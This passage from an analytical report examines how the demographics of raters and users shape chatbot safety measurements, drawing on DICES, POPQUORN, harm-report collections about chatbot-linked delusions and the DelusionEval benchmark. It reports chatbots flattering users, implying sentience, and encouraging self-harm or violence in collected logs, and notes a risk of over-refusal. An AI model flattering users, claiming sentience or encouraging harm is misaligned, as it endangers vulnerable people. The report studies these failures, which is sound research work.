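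Some of that improvement came from the profiles helping the models estimate how people in general would react to a text, which shouldn't depend on who the rater is. So the size of the gain doesn't measure how much groups differ.

This reply does not resolve the privacy argument, since a useful record can still be dangerous. But failing to collect the data can also do harm. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many US states and local authorities did not record patients' race. This hid how badly the disease was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities until the data improved. Similarly, a chatbot could harm disabled people at a higher rate, and a company with no record of disability could not calculate the difference.

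Companies can look for unequal treatment without asking every user for demographic information. Andrus and Villeneuve point to small-scale data collection and interviews as alternatives. A company could pay a panel of disabled people to test the chatbot with invented problems, store their profiles separately, and leave its customers' private chats unlabelled. It would learn less about what disabled customers ask in private, but it could still find problems, such as the chatbot repeatedly telling deaf people to phone for help.

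## Does the rater's group change how much harm is counted?

Supporters of broad recruitment expect raters from different groups to find different amounts of harm in the same conversations, while critics of demographic labels expect any gap between groups to be small compared with the differences between individuals. The best data for testing these predictions come from DICES, in which an unusually large number of people with known backgrounds rated the same chatbot conversations.

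### The conversations and raters in DICES

Aroyo and colleagues took 1,340 conversations from a collection of about 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke LaMDA into an unsafe reply. Raters judged only the chatbot's last reply, answering between 16 and 24 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of company policy, such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe, so some replies may have been rated unsafe only because they discussed a controversial topic.

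The dataset has two parts. In the first, 173 raters (93 in India and 80 in the United States) judged 990 conversations, but each rater saw only some of them. In the second, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of these 123 raters in each of 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and recruited almost equal numbers of women and men.

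The pool became less balanced when the researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Fourteen of the 19 were men, so the pool lost almost a quarter of its men but only 8% of its women. The remaining 104 included 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters, but nearly half belonged to Generation Z, the youngest age group. Disagreeing with other raters unusually often was another warning sign, according to *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023). The researchers reviewed each suspicious case by hand before removing anyone, but a check like this can still exclude people who notice harm that most raters miss.

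After these removals, each conversation had roughly 60 to 104 ratings, whereas most projects collect three to five. Suppose 30% of all possible raters would call a reply unsafe. Three raters picked at random will produce an "unsafe" majority about 22% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who gets the task. With a hundred random raters, the share who call the reply unsafe would usually be within about nine percentage points of the true 30%.

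Small panels also make comparing groups of raters almost impossible. If Aroyo and colleagues had picked three of their 104 raters at random for each conversation, nearly half of the conversations would have had no Black rater. Instead, the full pool, including 23 Black and 25 white raters, judged all 350 conversations.

### How a multilevel model separates the conversation, the rater and the group

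Comparing each group's average rating can mislead, because a group may look strict only because its members happened to get the worst conversations. Homan and colleagues used a multilevel model, which estimates several influences on a rating at once:

tendency to answer "unsafe" = overall average + conversation + rater + group + leftover

The model estimates a conversation's effect from the ratings of everyone who saw it. If most raters object to a reply, the model attributes their objections to the reply rather than to strictness in any of the raters.

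The model estimates the rater's effect by comparing one person's ratings with other people's ratings of the same conversations. If a rater named Maya marks 40 out of 100 conversations unsafe and others mark an average of 25, she is 15 points stricter than they are. If raters who share her ethnicity are on average 5 points stricter than everyone else, the model attributes about 5 of those points to her group and the other 10 to Maya herself. The leftover variation includes carelessness and Maya's reaction to a particular reply.

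The model uses the variation among raters within the group to estimate whether those 5 points could be due to chance. The 23 Black raters gave 8,050 ratings, but two or three very strict raters could raise the group's average. An analysis without a rater effect treats the 8,050 ratings as if they came from 8,050 people, so it reports far too much certainty.

A model can also include combinations of identities, such as gender with ethnicity. Researchers can then see if women are stricter than men in one ethnic group and more lenient in another. Without these combinations, the model's estimate of the gap between women and men is the same for every ethnic group.

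### Which groups reported more harm

Homan and colleagues applied these models to 101,286 ratings of all 1,340 conversations by 252 people. The table below uses their simpler model, without combinations. For a conversation that a typical white rater would have a 20% chance of calling unsafe, it shows the chance that a typical rater from each other group would do the same, with age, gender and education held equal. The paper reports its estimates as odds ratios, but it describes a probit model, which doesn't produce odds ratios, so the figures here are the estimates converted into probabilities.

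| Rater's group | People | Chance of answering "unsafe" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 48 | 20% (baseline) | |
| East Asian | 24 | 7% | 3–13% |
| Black | 30 | 24% | 14–38% |
| Latino | 36 | 28% | 17–41% |
| Multiracial | 11 | 29% | 13–51% |
| Indigenous | 10 | 49% | 26–73% |
| South Asian | 46 | 61% | 47–74% |

East Asian raters reported less harm than white raters, while Indigenous and South Asian raters reported more. If a white rater had a 20% chance of answering "unsafe", the intervals for Black, Latino and multiracial raters would all include 20%, so these groups may not differ from white raters. Women may not differ from men either. If a man had a 20% chance of answering "unsafe", a similar woman would have a 27% chance, with an interval from 19% to 35%.

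Age had the clearest effect, with younger raters reporting more harm. One passage in the paper mistakenly states the reverse, but the paper's estimates, graph and discussion all show this pattern.

The South Asian figure is the largest in the table but probably not the most reliable. Almost all the raters in that category lived in India, so the gap could reflect ethnicity, national culture, unfamiliarity with American references, or how a contractor in India recruited and trained its staff.

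The gap also shrinks under a more flexible model. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the same ratings but lets group gaps vary between the three batches of data. In the first batch, if a white man had a 20% chance of answering "unsafe", a similar South Asian man would have a 27% chance, with an interval of 15% to 43% that includes no difference. The gap was much wider in the third batch, but all the raters in that batch lived in the United States, and only five of them were South Asian by the paper's count.

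### Where only combinations of identities showed an effect

In the 2024 analysis, the average gap between women and men was modest, but its size and direction varied by ethnic group. If the men in each group had a 20% chance of calling a reply unsafe, the chance would be about 26% for white women, 44% for South Asian women and 8% for East Asian women. The evidence that the gender gap differs from the one among white raters is reasonably good for East Asian raters but borderline for South Asian raters, for whom the interval just includes no difference.

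A safety team that hired equal numbers of women and men would not control for ethnic differences among the women. If most of them were East Asian, they might lower the measured harm rate, while a group of mostly South Asian women might raise it considerably. Homan and colleagues noticed that South Asian women disagreed with other raters most on conversations where they may have lacked the cultural context, so they may have reported some of the extra harm because they misunderstood the conversation.

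They also conclude that ethnicity affects ratings only in combination with something else, such as gender or the severity of the conversation. Their results don't support so strong a claim. In a model that includes these combinations, the figure for "South Asian" describes only South Asian men in the first batch, not South Asian raters in general. The simpler model, which estimates each group's general gap, showed one for three groups. Adding the combinations also improved predictions only slightly.

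Some of the more striking results for combinations of demographic traits come from very few raters. Less educated Indigenous raters seemed about three times as likely to report harm as the model would otherwise predict, but the interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7 times, and there were only ten Indigenous raters across all education levels.

### How a majority vote can erase a small group's judgement

Even a large gap between groups' ratings may not affect a dataset's labels, because most projects combine the ratings by majority vote. Suppose 100 raters, 10 of them disabled, judge the invented conversation in which a chatbot wrote a string of jokes about a deaf colleague. If 80% of the disabled raters and 20% of the others find it unsafe, only 26 raters (8 disabled and 18 others) vote "unsafe", and the dataset records the conversation as safe.

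Now put 100 conversations like this one into a test of 1,000. Everyone agrees that another 50 are unsafe and that the remaining 850 are safe. The chatbot's harm rate then depends on both the mix of raters and the way the team combines their votes:

| Disabled share of raters | Majority of a large pool | Majority of five random raters | Average of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
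| 30% | 5% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| 60% | 15% | 11.1% | 10.6% |

In a large pool, raising the share of disabled raters from 10% to 30% does not change the majority vote. The vote changes only when disabled raters make up more than half of the pool, and then the harm rate triples. So a team could recruit widely and record every rater's identity but still get the same labels if it takes a majority vote.

A team could instead call a conversation unsafe whenever most raters in any one group object. The harm rate in the example would then be 15% with any mix of raters. But in a group of three raters, two people could decide the label, and Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that sees harm could lead to over-refusal. Publishing each group's votes separately avoids both problems, though anyone who trains a classifier on the data must still choose a rule.

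In a real case from DICES, a writer told LaMDA, "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when they returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Unsafe ratings came from 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters. At those rates, a panel of three Black raters deciding by majority vote would label the reply unsafe about 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for a panel of three white raters.

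Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and it is not typical. Across all the conversations, the estimated gap between Black and white raters was only about four points and could be zero. Black and white Americans probably disagree less about medical misinformation than they did about lynching. STAR's results fit this, since in-group raters found clearly more hate speech but hardly more stereotyping.

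### POPQUORN

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) tested whether such gaps appear among ordinary Americans. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from a sample of 1,484 people that matches the US population in sex, age and ethnicity. Only one of its four tasks is close to safety rating. In that task, 262 people scored 1,500 Reddit comments, about 50 each, from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive").

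In POPQUORN, Black raters scored the same Reddit comments about 0.29 points higher than white raters did. Women's and men's scores did not differ, while non-binary people gave lower scores than either. People in their early sixties scored comments about 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did, the opposite of the age effect in DICES. Pei and Jurgens suggest that older people may be less used to how people write on Reddit. A team that applied POPQUORN's age effect to chatbot safety would have adjusted its harm rates in the wrong direction.

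The ethnic gap may partly reflect how people use a five-point scale. In another POPQUORN task, Black participants also rated the same emails as more polite than other participants did. If some people tend to choose higher numbers, they will rate comments as more offensive and emails as more polite without being more sensitive to offence.

Pei and Jurgens' model also includes an effect for each comment but not for each rater. It therefore treats one person's 50 ratings as if they came from 50 people, so the paper understates the uncertainty in its results. Smaller results, such as the one for non-binary raters, may not hold in a model that includes an effect for each rater.

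They also found that white raters' average scores correlated more closely with the comments' original scores (0.66) than Black or Asian raters' averages did (about 0.4), and concluded that white people probably did most of the original rating. But each comment had fewer than nine ratings, and in a representative sample only about one of those would come from a Black rater. An average of one rating is noisier than an average of five or six, so the correlation for Black raters would be lower even if the two groups agreed perfectly.

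### Replications and null results

Most studies since DICES and POPQUORN have also found group effects, but small ones. Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed eight datasets, using models with an effect for each rater where the data allowed. Age, gender and (where recorded) ethnicity improved the predictions in six of the eight. The two null results may have arisen because one dataset had no ethnicity data and 97% of the raters in the other came from a single cultural zone. On average, these attributes accounted for about 5% of the differences between raters, and for 7.4% in the DICES data from India and the United States.

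A rater's country of residence explained about as much of the DICES data as all the other attributes together (7.6%). If raters were split evenly between the two countries, this would roughly correspond to American raters having a 20% chance of calling a reply unsafe and Indian raters a 35% chance. That is a real gap, but much smaller than the one between white and South Asian raters in Homan and colleagues' simpler model.

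Saakyan and colleagues also found that, of 990 DICES conversations, 107 would probably be called unsafe by most Indian raters but not most American raters, and 23 by most American raters but not most Indian raters. A harm rate based on majority votes would therefore be about eight percentage points higher with Indian raters. Some of these conversations probably met the definition by chance, since a stricter definition reduced the share of such items across the datasets from roughly 10% to 3%.

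*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts were chosen because people were likely to disagree about them, which should have given group differences a good chance to appear. Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. The prompts' subject matter explained 27%.

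Ethnicity and sexual orientation did not predict the ratings in Li and colleagues' data unless the model combined them with another variable. Personal experience of toxic behaviour online was among the strongest predictors, and raters with more of it gave higher scores. Non-straight raters reported more of this experience, so sexual orientation may affect ratings partly through it. Like POPQUORN's model, the model for these traits had no term for individual raters, so it overstates statistical significance.

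Other results are closer to null:

- *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled the labelling rules that each demographic group in DICES seemed to follow. Groups did have rules of their own, but these were often different routes to the same label.
- When Maurer and colleagues split a set of toxicity ratings into three parts, the only individual rater characteristics that predicted the ratings in all three were whether the rater was fine with seeing the particular comment and whether they wanted it removed. Both are so close to asking whether the comment is toxic that they explain very little.
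- *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that raters' backgrounds explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variation in ten datasets of subjective judgements.

The evidence for a group difference was stronger for images. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women and non-white raters gave AI-generated pictures higher harm scores than men and white raters did. One explanation the study considers is that the women and non-white raters were more sensitive to the kinds of pictures that more often showed people like them.

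### Groups compared with individuals and conversations

In Homan and colleagues' model without demographic attributes, about 32% of the variation in DICES ratings came from differences between conversations, 28% from differences between individual raters, and the remaining 40% from individual reactions to particular replies. Saakyan and colleagues found that demographic attributes account for 7.4% of the differences between raters in part of the same dataset. If the same share applies here, demographic attributes account for only about 2% of all the variation.

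Individual raters also differ widely in the same model. If a typical rater has a 20% chance of calling a reply unsafe, a fairly strict rater (stricter than about five in six people) has a 50% chance, and an equally lenient one has a 5% chance. In the earlier table, the figures for East Asian raters (7%) and Indigenous raters (49%) are close to 5% and 50%, and the South Asian figure is outside that range, but the figures for Black, Latino and multiracial raters are much nearer to 20%. Because demographic attributes account for so little of the variation overall, which three individuals rate a conversation still matters more than their demographics in a project with three raters per conversation.

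This supports the critics' claim about individuals, and assuming that a particular Indian rater will be strict would repeat the ecological fallacy. But the eight-point difference between Indian and American majorities is a gap between groups, and it would remain even if Google hired ten thousand raters in each country.

Expertise had a larger effect than nationality. Google's safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations in the second part of DICES. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the majority of the crowd chose safe. The reverse happened in 4%. Using the experts' labels instead of the crowd's would therefore raise the harm rate by 26 points. Whether the raters were experts is thus more important to report alongside a harm rate than their ethnicity.

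The rater's group changes how much harm is counted, but for many groups the average effect is modest, and it varies with the subject of the conversation. Recruiting raters from a group seems most worthwhile for conversations about that group or about something its members know well. For other conversations, the evidence is stronger for hiring more raters per conversation than for matching a long list of demographic quotas.

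### An experiment that could settle the size of the effect

No study in Saakyan and colleagues' review balanced its raters on both cultural background and the usual demographic attributes. D3 came closest, balancing age and gender within each cultural region. About 4,300 people in more than ten countries rated how offensive some 4,600 texts were, and D3 was the only dataset in which the effects of age and gender clearly differed between regions. But it did not record ethnicity, and its raters were not judging whether a chatbot's replies were safe.

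A better test would have several hundred people in each of several countries rate the same chatbot conversations. Some conversations would mention the raters' own groups and others would not. The researchers would record disability and sexual orientation as well as age, gender and ethnicity, and would recruit enough disabled raters to compare them with others. The DICES data don't allow that comparison.

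They would also need to recruit each group through two separate channels, such as a contractor and a survey company in India. If the two Indian samples differed from each other as much as they differed from the Americans, the gap in DICES would probably come from recruitment and training rather than culture. Asking everyone to rate some of the conversations again a few weeks later would show how much of the remaining 40% is carelessness and how much is a stable opinion about a particular reply.

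Critics of demographic labels would be right about raters if ratings differed no more between groups than between two samples of the same group, even for conversations that mention one of the groups. But if disabled raters in both samples and in every country objected to jokes about a deaf colleague that most other raters found acceptable, a dataset without disabled raters would undercount that harm.

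## Does the choice of users change which harms are found?

Researchers can compare two groups of raters by showing both the same conversation, but they can't compare groups of users this way because each user has a different conversation. PRISM showed that people from different groups bring different topics to a chatbot, but almost none of its conversations were harmful, so it can't show whether these groups also run into different harms. Better evidence comes from people who say that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them.

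These collections show that recruitment strongly affects which harms researchers find. For example, users and their relatives describe quite different harms. The collections are much less informative about gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation and disability, because they mostly lack data on these characteristics.

### What 19 chat logs contain

The most detailed collection is the 391,562 messages from 19 people that Moore and colleagues gathered between September 2025 and January 2026. They listed 28 things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious, and used the model Gemini 3 Flash to check every message for them. The table below gives some of the results.

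| Behaviour | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| Chatbot flatters or echoes the user | more than 70% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot attaches grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot discourages self-harm or suggests outside help | 56.4% of cases where the user expressed suicidal thoughts |
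| Chatbot encourages or helps with self-harm | 9.9% of the same cases |
| Chatbot discourages violence | 16.7% of cases where the user expressed violent thoughts |
| Chatbot encourages violence | 33.3% of the same cases |

One passage in the paper puts the last figure at 17%, but the introduction and a chart caption both give a third.

The figures for suicide and violence are based on more reliable labels than the others, because two of the researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, so an unchecked count of violent messages would have been about 60% too high. For the other behaviours, they checked only a sample, on which Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

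Because the sample includes only people whose logs show delusions, these rates don't apply to chatbot users in general. A few people also dominate the messages, as they did in Anthropic's red teaming. One user supplied 31% of the messages and two supplied 48%, while the five people who sent in a single conversation each supplied less than 1% between them. A rate calculated over all messages therefore mostly describes how chatbots replied to a handful of people. (Moore and colleagues averaged over people for some of their results, which avoids this problem.)

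The recruitment also favoured delusions over other kinds of harm. Moore and colleagues invited people to discuss any way in which chatbots might unintentionally cause harm, but they advertised the survey partly through a Bloomberg feature about chatbot delusions. About half of the logs involve a belief that the AI is sentient, and about half involve an imaginary scientific breakthrough, such as faster-than-light travel. The deaf man whom a chatbot told to phone a helpline about his chest pain would have had little reason to respond, and the researchers would have excluded his log anyway because it contained no delusions.

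They also excluded eight non-English logs, which would have made up 30% of the sample if all eight had otherwise qualified.

Readers can't compare the harm to men and women in these logs either. A support group passed on some of the logs without demographic information, and every question in the researchers' own survey was optional. According to the text, three men and one woman gave their details, but a table lists four men and one woman. Gender is therefore unknown for at least 14 of the 19 people, and the paper doesn't report anyone's ethnicity, sexual orientation or disability.

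### Users and relatives report different harms

The support group, the Human Line Project, also runs an online form for reporting harm from chatbots. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 usable reports submitted through the form between August 2025 and February 2026. Some of the same people may be in both collections, so agreement between the two collections isn't independent confirmation.

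Users wrote 95 of the reports about themselves. Relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. Clinicians then noted which symptoms, harms and chatbot behaviours each report mentioned. They found delusions in 102 reports (55%), but the two kinds of report otherwise differed a great deal:

| Mentioned in the report | Users (95) | Relatives and others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
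| Loss of insight (not recognising one's own illness) | 22% | 60% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Hospital admission | 20% | 22% |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21% | 4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

Morrin and colleagues point out that someone in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it. A spouse or parent can see that something is wrong, but relatives often don't see the chat, which probably explains why only one relative reported that the chatbot had encouraged harm. Four second-hand reports described a death by suicide, which no user could have reported.

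Morrin and colleagues also suggest that relatives may report more severe cases. This can't explain all the gaps between relatives' and users' reports, because both kinds mention hospital admission about equally often, and each includes eight cases of involuntary admission. The form may have widened some of the gaps. The version for relatives had separate questions on whether the person had isolated themselves and whether they had described the AI as conscious, alive or a real person. Relatives mentioned both far more often than users did.

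The overall figures depend on the mix of reporters, just as a harm rate depends on the mix of groups. Isolation appears in 57% of reports, but it would have appeared in about 44% if users had written three-quarters of them. The problem is starker for age, because users' own reports cover 12 of the 13 people under 18. A project that had relied on relatives would have found almost no harm to children.

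### What the report forms left out

Only 80 of the 185 reports give a gender (55 men and 25 women). They are weak evidence that chatbots cause this kind of harm mainly to men, because 74 of the 80 answers come from the form for relatives, where the question is badly worded. Other questions on that form are about "the person", but this one is "What is your gender?", so a woman reporting her husband's delusions could reasonably have answered "female". If everyone took the question literally, only the six first-hand answers (four men and two women) describe the person who was harmed.

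The form also offered "NonBinary" and "Other", but Morrin and colleagues give figures only for men and women, so readers can't tell whether anyone chose those options.

The form for relatives had no questions about ethnicity, sexual orientation, disability or earlier diagnoses. The published results don't include the first three for users either, apart from psychiatric and neurodevelopmental diagnoses. Because relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses, only 9% of their reports mention a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55% of users' own reports. The combined figure of 32% is almost certainly too low, and a reader who missed the footnote might conclude that chatbots mostly harm people with no psychiatric history.

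North America accounts for 127 of the reports (68.6%), Europe for 26, Asia for three and Africa for one, while 21 give no location. The Human Line Project is based in Montreal, and few people in Jakarta or Lagos have probably heard of it, so the low count from Asia is not evidence that chatbots rarely cause delusions there.

### From chat logs to a benchmark

Developers may never read these papers closely, but they could still end up relying on the same few people through a benchmark. For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues turned the chat logs of 18 users into a standard test in five steps:

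1. They cut the conversations into overlapping stretches of up to 20 messages.
2. For each of 16 chatbot behaviours, they looked for the stretches in which the behaviour was most frequent, starting with the top tenth.
3. A language model scored these stretches on how clearly they showed the behaviour and how well they made sense without the earlier conversation.
4. Eight researchers read the best candidates, removed identifying details and kept up to 50 for each behaviour, leaving 589 different stretches in all.
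5. The model being tested receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes a reply, which GPT-5.1 judges. It then moves on to the user's next real message, with the original chatbot's reply in place of its own.

The tested model is new, but the user's side of every conversation comes from the same 18 people, who each supplied between 3 and 99 stretches. Even fewer people supplied the stretches that test the most dangerous behaviours. The 28 that test whether a model encourages violence come from four people, and the 21 that test whether it helps with self-harm come from five. One user in the original logs wanted to kill OpenAI employees because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. A model might learn to handle threats like that and still respond badly to a man who wants to hurt his wife.

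Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be skewed towards these users' problems. They removed each of the 18 participants in turn and repeated 17 comparisons between models, and all 17 pointed in the same direction every time. No single participant therefore determined the direction of these comparisons, but this check can't detect the effect of a missing group. If none of the participants were teenagers, for example, it couldn't show how the models treat teenagers.

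The check also leaves much uncertainty about the rarest harms. GPT-4o encouraged or helped with harm 6.2 percentage points more often than the newer GPT-5.4, but the interval runs from 0 to 15.2 points because only eight people's conversations contributed to the estimate.

Selecting short, self-contained excerpts from conversations may make models look safer than they are with heavy users. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Not every conversation had that many earlier messages, so some of the increase may come from a change in which conversations were compared. Still, a test built only from brief users' chats would probably miss a failure that heavy users encounter.

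### Who uses chatbots for support

To judge whether a group is over-represented among people harmed, researchers need to know how many of its members use chatbots in a similar way. About one in ten US adults use them for emotional support or advice, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people. Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026) breaks the results down by race:

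| Use | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian (English speakers only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or advice | 7% | 13% | 15% | 17% |
| Companionship | 2% | 7% | 5% | 9% |

Not all of these differences are statistically significant, but combined with each group's share of the population, they suggest that white people make up somewhat less than half of the Americans who use chatbots for emotional support. A sample of harmed users that was 80% white, like the respondents to Anthropic's survey, would therefore look badly skewed. Neither of the two collections of harm reports ethnicity, so we can't tell whether they have this problem.

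Pew Research Center (2026) found that women were slightly more likely than men to use chatbots for emotional support, and equally likely to use them for companionship. Women also seem to make up about half of ChatGPT's users, judging by their names. So if most of the people in the harm reports really are men, it isn't because men use chatbots more for support.

However, a delusion can begin without a request for support. Several people in the 19 logs started by brainstorming inventions, discussing physics or writing fiction. In the same Pew survey, men were somewhat more likely than women to use chatbots for information, work and entertainment, so they may have more of the conversations that lead users to believe wrongly that they have made a breakthrough.

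The ages of the people in the harm reports are less surprising, because they are fairly similar to the ages of people who get emotional support from chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in five adults under 30 get such support, twice the average for all adults. This implies that adults under 30 make up roughly 40% of the adults who do so. In Morrin and colleagues' reports, a quarter of those harmed were 27 or younger and half were 35 or younger. The comparison is inexact because the reports also include children and people outside the United States.

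These Pew surveys measure use but not harm. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring both in the same people. They surveyed 202 adults (56% women, 41% men) who had recently had mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. They asked everyone about both benefits and harms, so they did not have to rely on harmed people coming forward.

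Most of these participants already had professional care. The most common reason they gave for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden other people. Participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year described similar benefits to those who hadn't, but they reported more AI behaviour that could facilitate harm and more reliance on the AI. A survey of chatbot users in good mental health could therefore miss much of the harm, even if it found most of the benefits.

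The more serious people's own problems were, the less they supported a chatbot escalating a crisis, for instance by involving outside help. A panel of mostly healthy users might strongly approve of a chatbot that escalates quickly, even though the people most likely to trigger escalation would like it less. Escalation may still be right, since someone in danger may refuse help they need, but a developer who never asked these people wouldn't know that the feature might drive some of them away.

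### Recruiting from a community or a region

Researchers can also look for harms in a particular community instead of waiting for reports. The results are often specific and useful, but the conversations don't always come from people in that community.

Varadarajan and colleagues based their survey on posts from 33 Reddit communities, including ones for people with suicidal thoughts, bipolar disorder and AI partners. Members described what had happened to them but didn't supply the chats, so the researchers couldn't check what the chatbots had said.

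Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues at New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied chatbot advice to people whose partners use technology to spy on or harass them. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), they wanted to test realistic questions without asking survivors to relive their abuse, so they took questions from published interviews, Reddit and Quora. They put 193 of these questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots designed for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee.

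Experts found 81% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or ineffective, and 60% left out an important safety warning. In eight answers about phone spyware, the chatbot recommended a VPN, which hides internet traffic from outsiders but does nothing about software already on the phone. General red teaming would probably miss this kind of failure, because the advice sounds sensible and contains nothing offensive.

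Survivors supplied only some of the questions. Of the 431 that came from earlier research, 139 were at least partly in a survivor's own words, and the researchers wrote the rest from descriptions of abuse. They preferred real users' wording when choosing the final questions, but they couldn't confirm who had posted on Reddit or Quora. They flagged 54 of the 193 questions as possibly coming from an abuser. One of these was a request for spyware that works on a recent iPhone.

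Survivors did take part as judges, however. The researchers asked 114 of them whether they could act on the chatbots' advice. Some found the answers too long or too technical, or said they couldn't afford what the chatbot suggested. Others worried that the advice didn't account for the risk of provoking the abuser. Experts had also assessed safety, so survivors may not have been the only ones who could spot this danger. But the study shows that people can usefully judge conversations about their own situation without having to write them.

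Regional red teaming, by contrast, usually depends on local people to write the conversations. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had participants from nine Asian countries test chatbots for cultural bias, in English and in their own languages. An American tester would have struggled to write the same prompts, especially in languages such as Thai or Vietnamese.

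But a challenge like this differs from an American exercise in its testers, language and instructions, and any of these could explain why an unfamiliar stereotype came to light. STAR's finding that outsiders attack a group about as successfully as its members may not carry over to other countries, because STAR covered only US residents working in English. A fairer comparison would give the same instructions to people in Bangkok and to Thai speakers who grew up elsewhere, and check which stereotypes only the first group found.

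### Exposure, vulnerability and willingness to report

Suppose that men really do account for more reports of harm than women. They might have more of the risky conversations (exposure), be more likely to suffer harm from the same conversation (vulnerability), or be more likely to report the harm or have someone report it for them. These factors multiply:

reports from a group = number of users × exposure × vulnerability × reporting

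Here, exposure is the share of users who have a risky kind of conversation, vulnerability is the share of those users who are harmed, and reporting is the share of harmed users whose cases reach the researchers.

Morrin and colleagues' figures of 55 men and 25 women, taken at face value, give 2.2 reports about men for each report about a woman. If there were equal numbers of male and female users, this could be because men were 2.2 times as exposed as women, but no more vulnerable and no more likely to appear in a report. It could also be because men were about 30% higher on each of these three factors, since 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about 2.2. The reports alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

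There is some evidence for each factor. GPT-5.4 gave worse replies after a long conversation, so a group that chats for longer would encounter more harm even if the chatbot treated everyone alike. Some groups also have more reason to ask about dangerous situations. Prakash and colleagues cite estimates that nearly 30% of women and 54% of transgender or non-binary people experience violence from a partner during their lives. A transgender user may therefore be more likely to need advice about an abusive partner, and so more likely to receive bad advice, even if the chatbot gives everyone the same advice.

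Varadarajan and colleagues' results for people with suicidal thoughts may partly reflect exposure rather than vulnerability. Someone who tells a chatbot about wanting to die gives it a chance to respond badly that other users don't. Some of the study's analyses account for how distressed people were and how often they used AI, which helps, but people who use a chatbot equally often can talk about completely different things.

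People's willingness to report a harm probably depends on whether they blame the chatbot for it. In a June 2026 Pew survey, 39% of US adults said that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% said the opposite (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026). Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them*, reports that views differ by age and race. Members of a group that thinks well of chatbots may blame a breakdown on stress or lack of sleep and never report it. People who live alone may also be missing from relatives' reports, although isolation is one of the harms that relatives mention most.

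To measure exposure, researchers would need to know how much time each group spends in each kind of conversation. They could ask a broad sample of users to donate their logs and answer a short demographic survey, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Moore and colleagues suggest that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases, but these records would help measure exposure only if the companies also supplied figures for ordinary use by the same groups.

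Measuring vulnerability requires a study that follows people over time. Researchers would record their mental health at the start, ask everyone the same questions every few months, and compare people from different groups who had similar conversations. Without the first measurement, they couldn't tell whether heavy chatbot use had made people ill or people had turned to the chatbot because they were already becoming ill.

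The simplest way to check for skewed reporting is to find harmed people without relying on reports. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. Suppose a larger review found 100 harmed men and 100 harmed women, and patients or relatives had reported 11 of the men's cases and five of the women's. Differences in reporting would then explain the whole 2.2-to-1 gap. Medical records leave out anyone who never sees a psychiatrist, but those people are unlikely to be exactly the same ones who never hear about a support group's website.

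The answer would also affect what a safety team should do. If women are harmed as often as men but rarely report it, the team needs to recruit through other channels, such as clinics. If men have more of the risky conversations, the team should test more of those conversations, regardless of who writes them. If one group is more vulnerable to the same reply, the people judging that reply need to know something about who will read it.

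## Do safety classifiers and chatbots make more errors for thinly covered groups?

Safety classifiers and chatbots often make more errors for some groups than for others. Thin coverage in the training data is an obvious possible cause, but developers rarely publish how often each group appears in that data, so most audits can measure a gap between groups but can't explain it. The clearest evidence about the cause comes from researchers who changed the training data and measured the errors again.

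### How skewed data leads to both kinds of error

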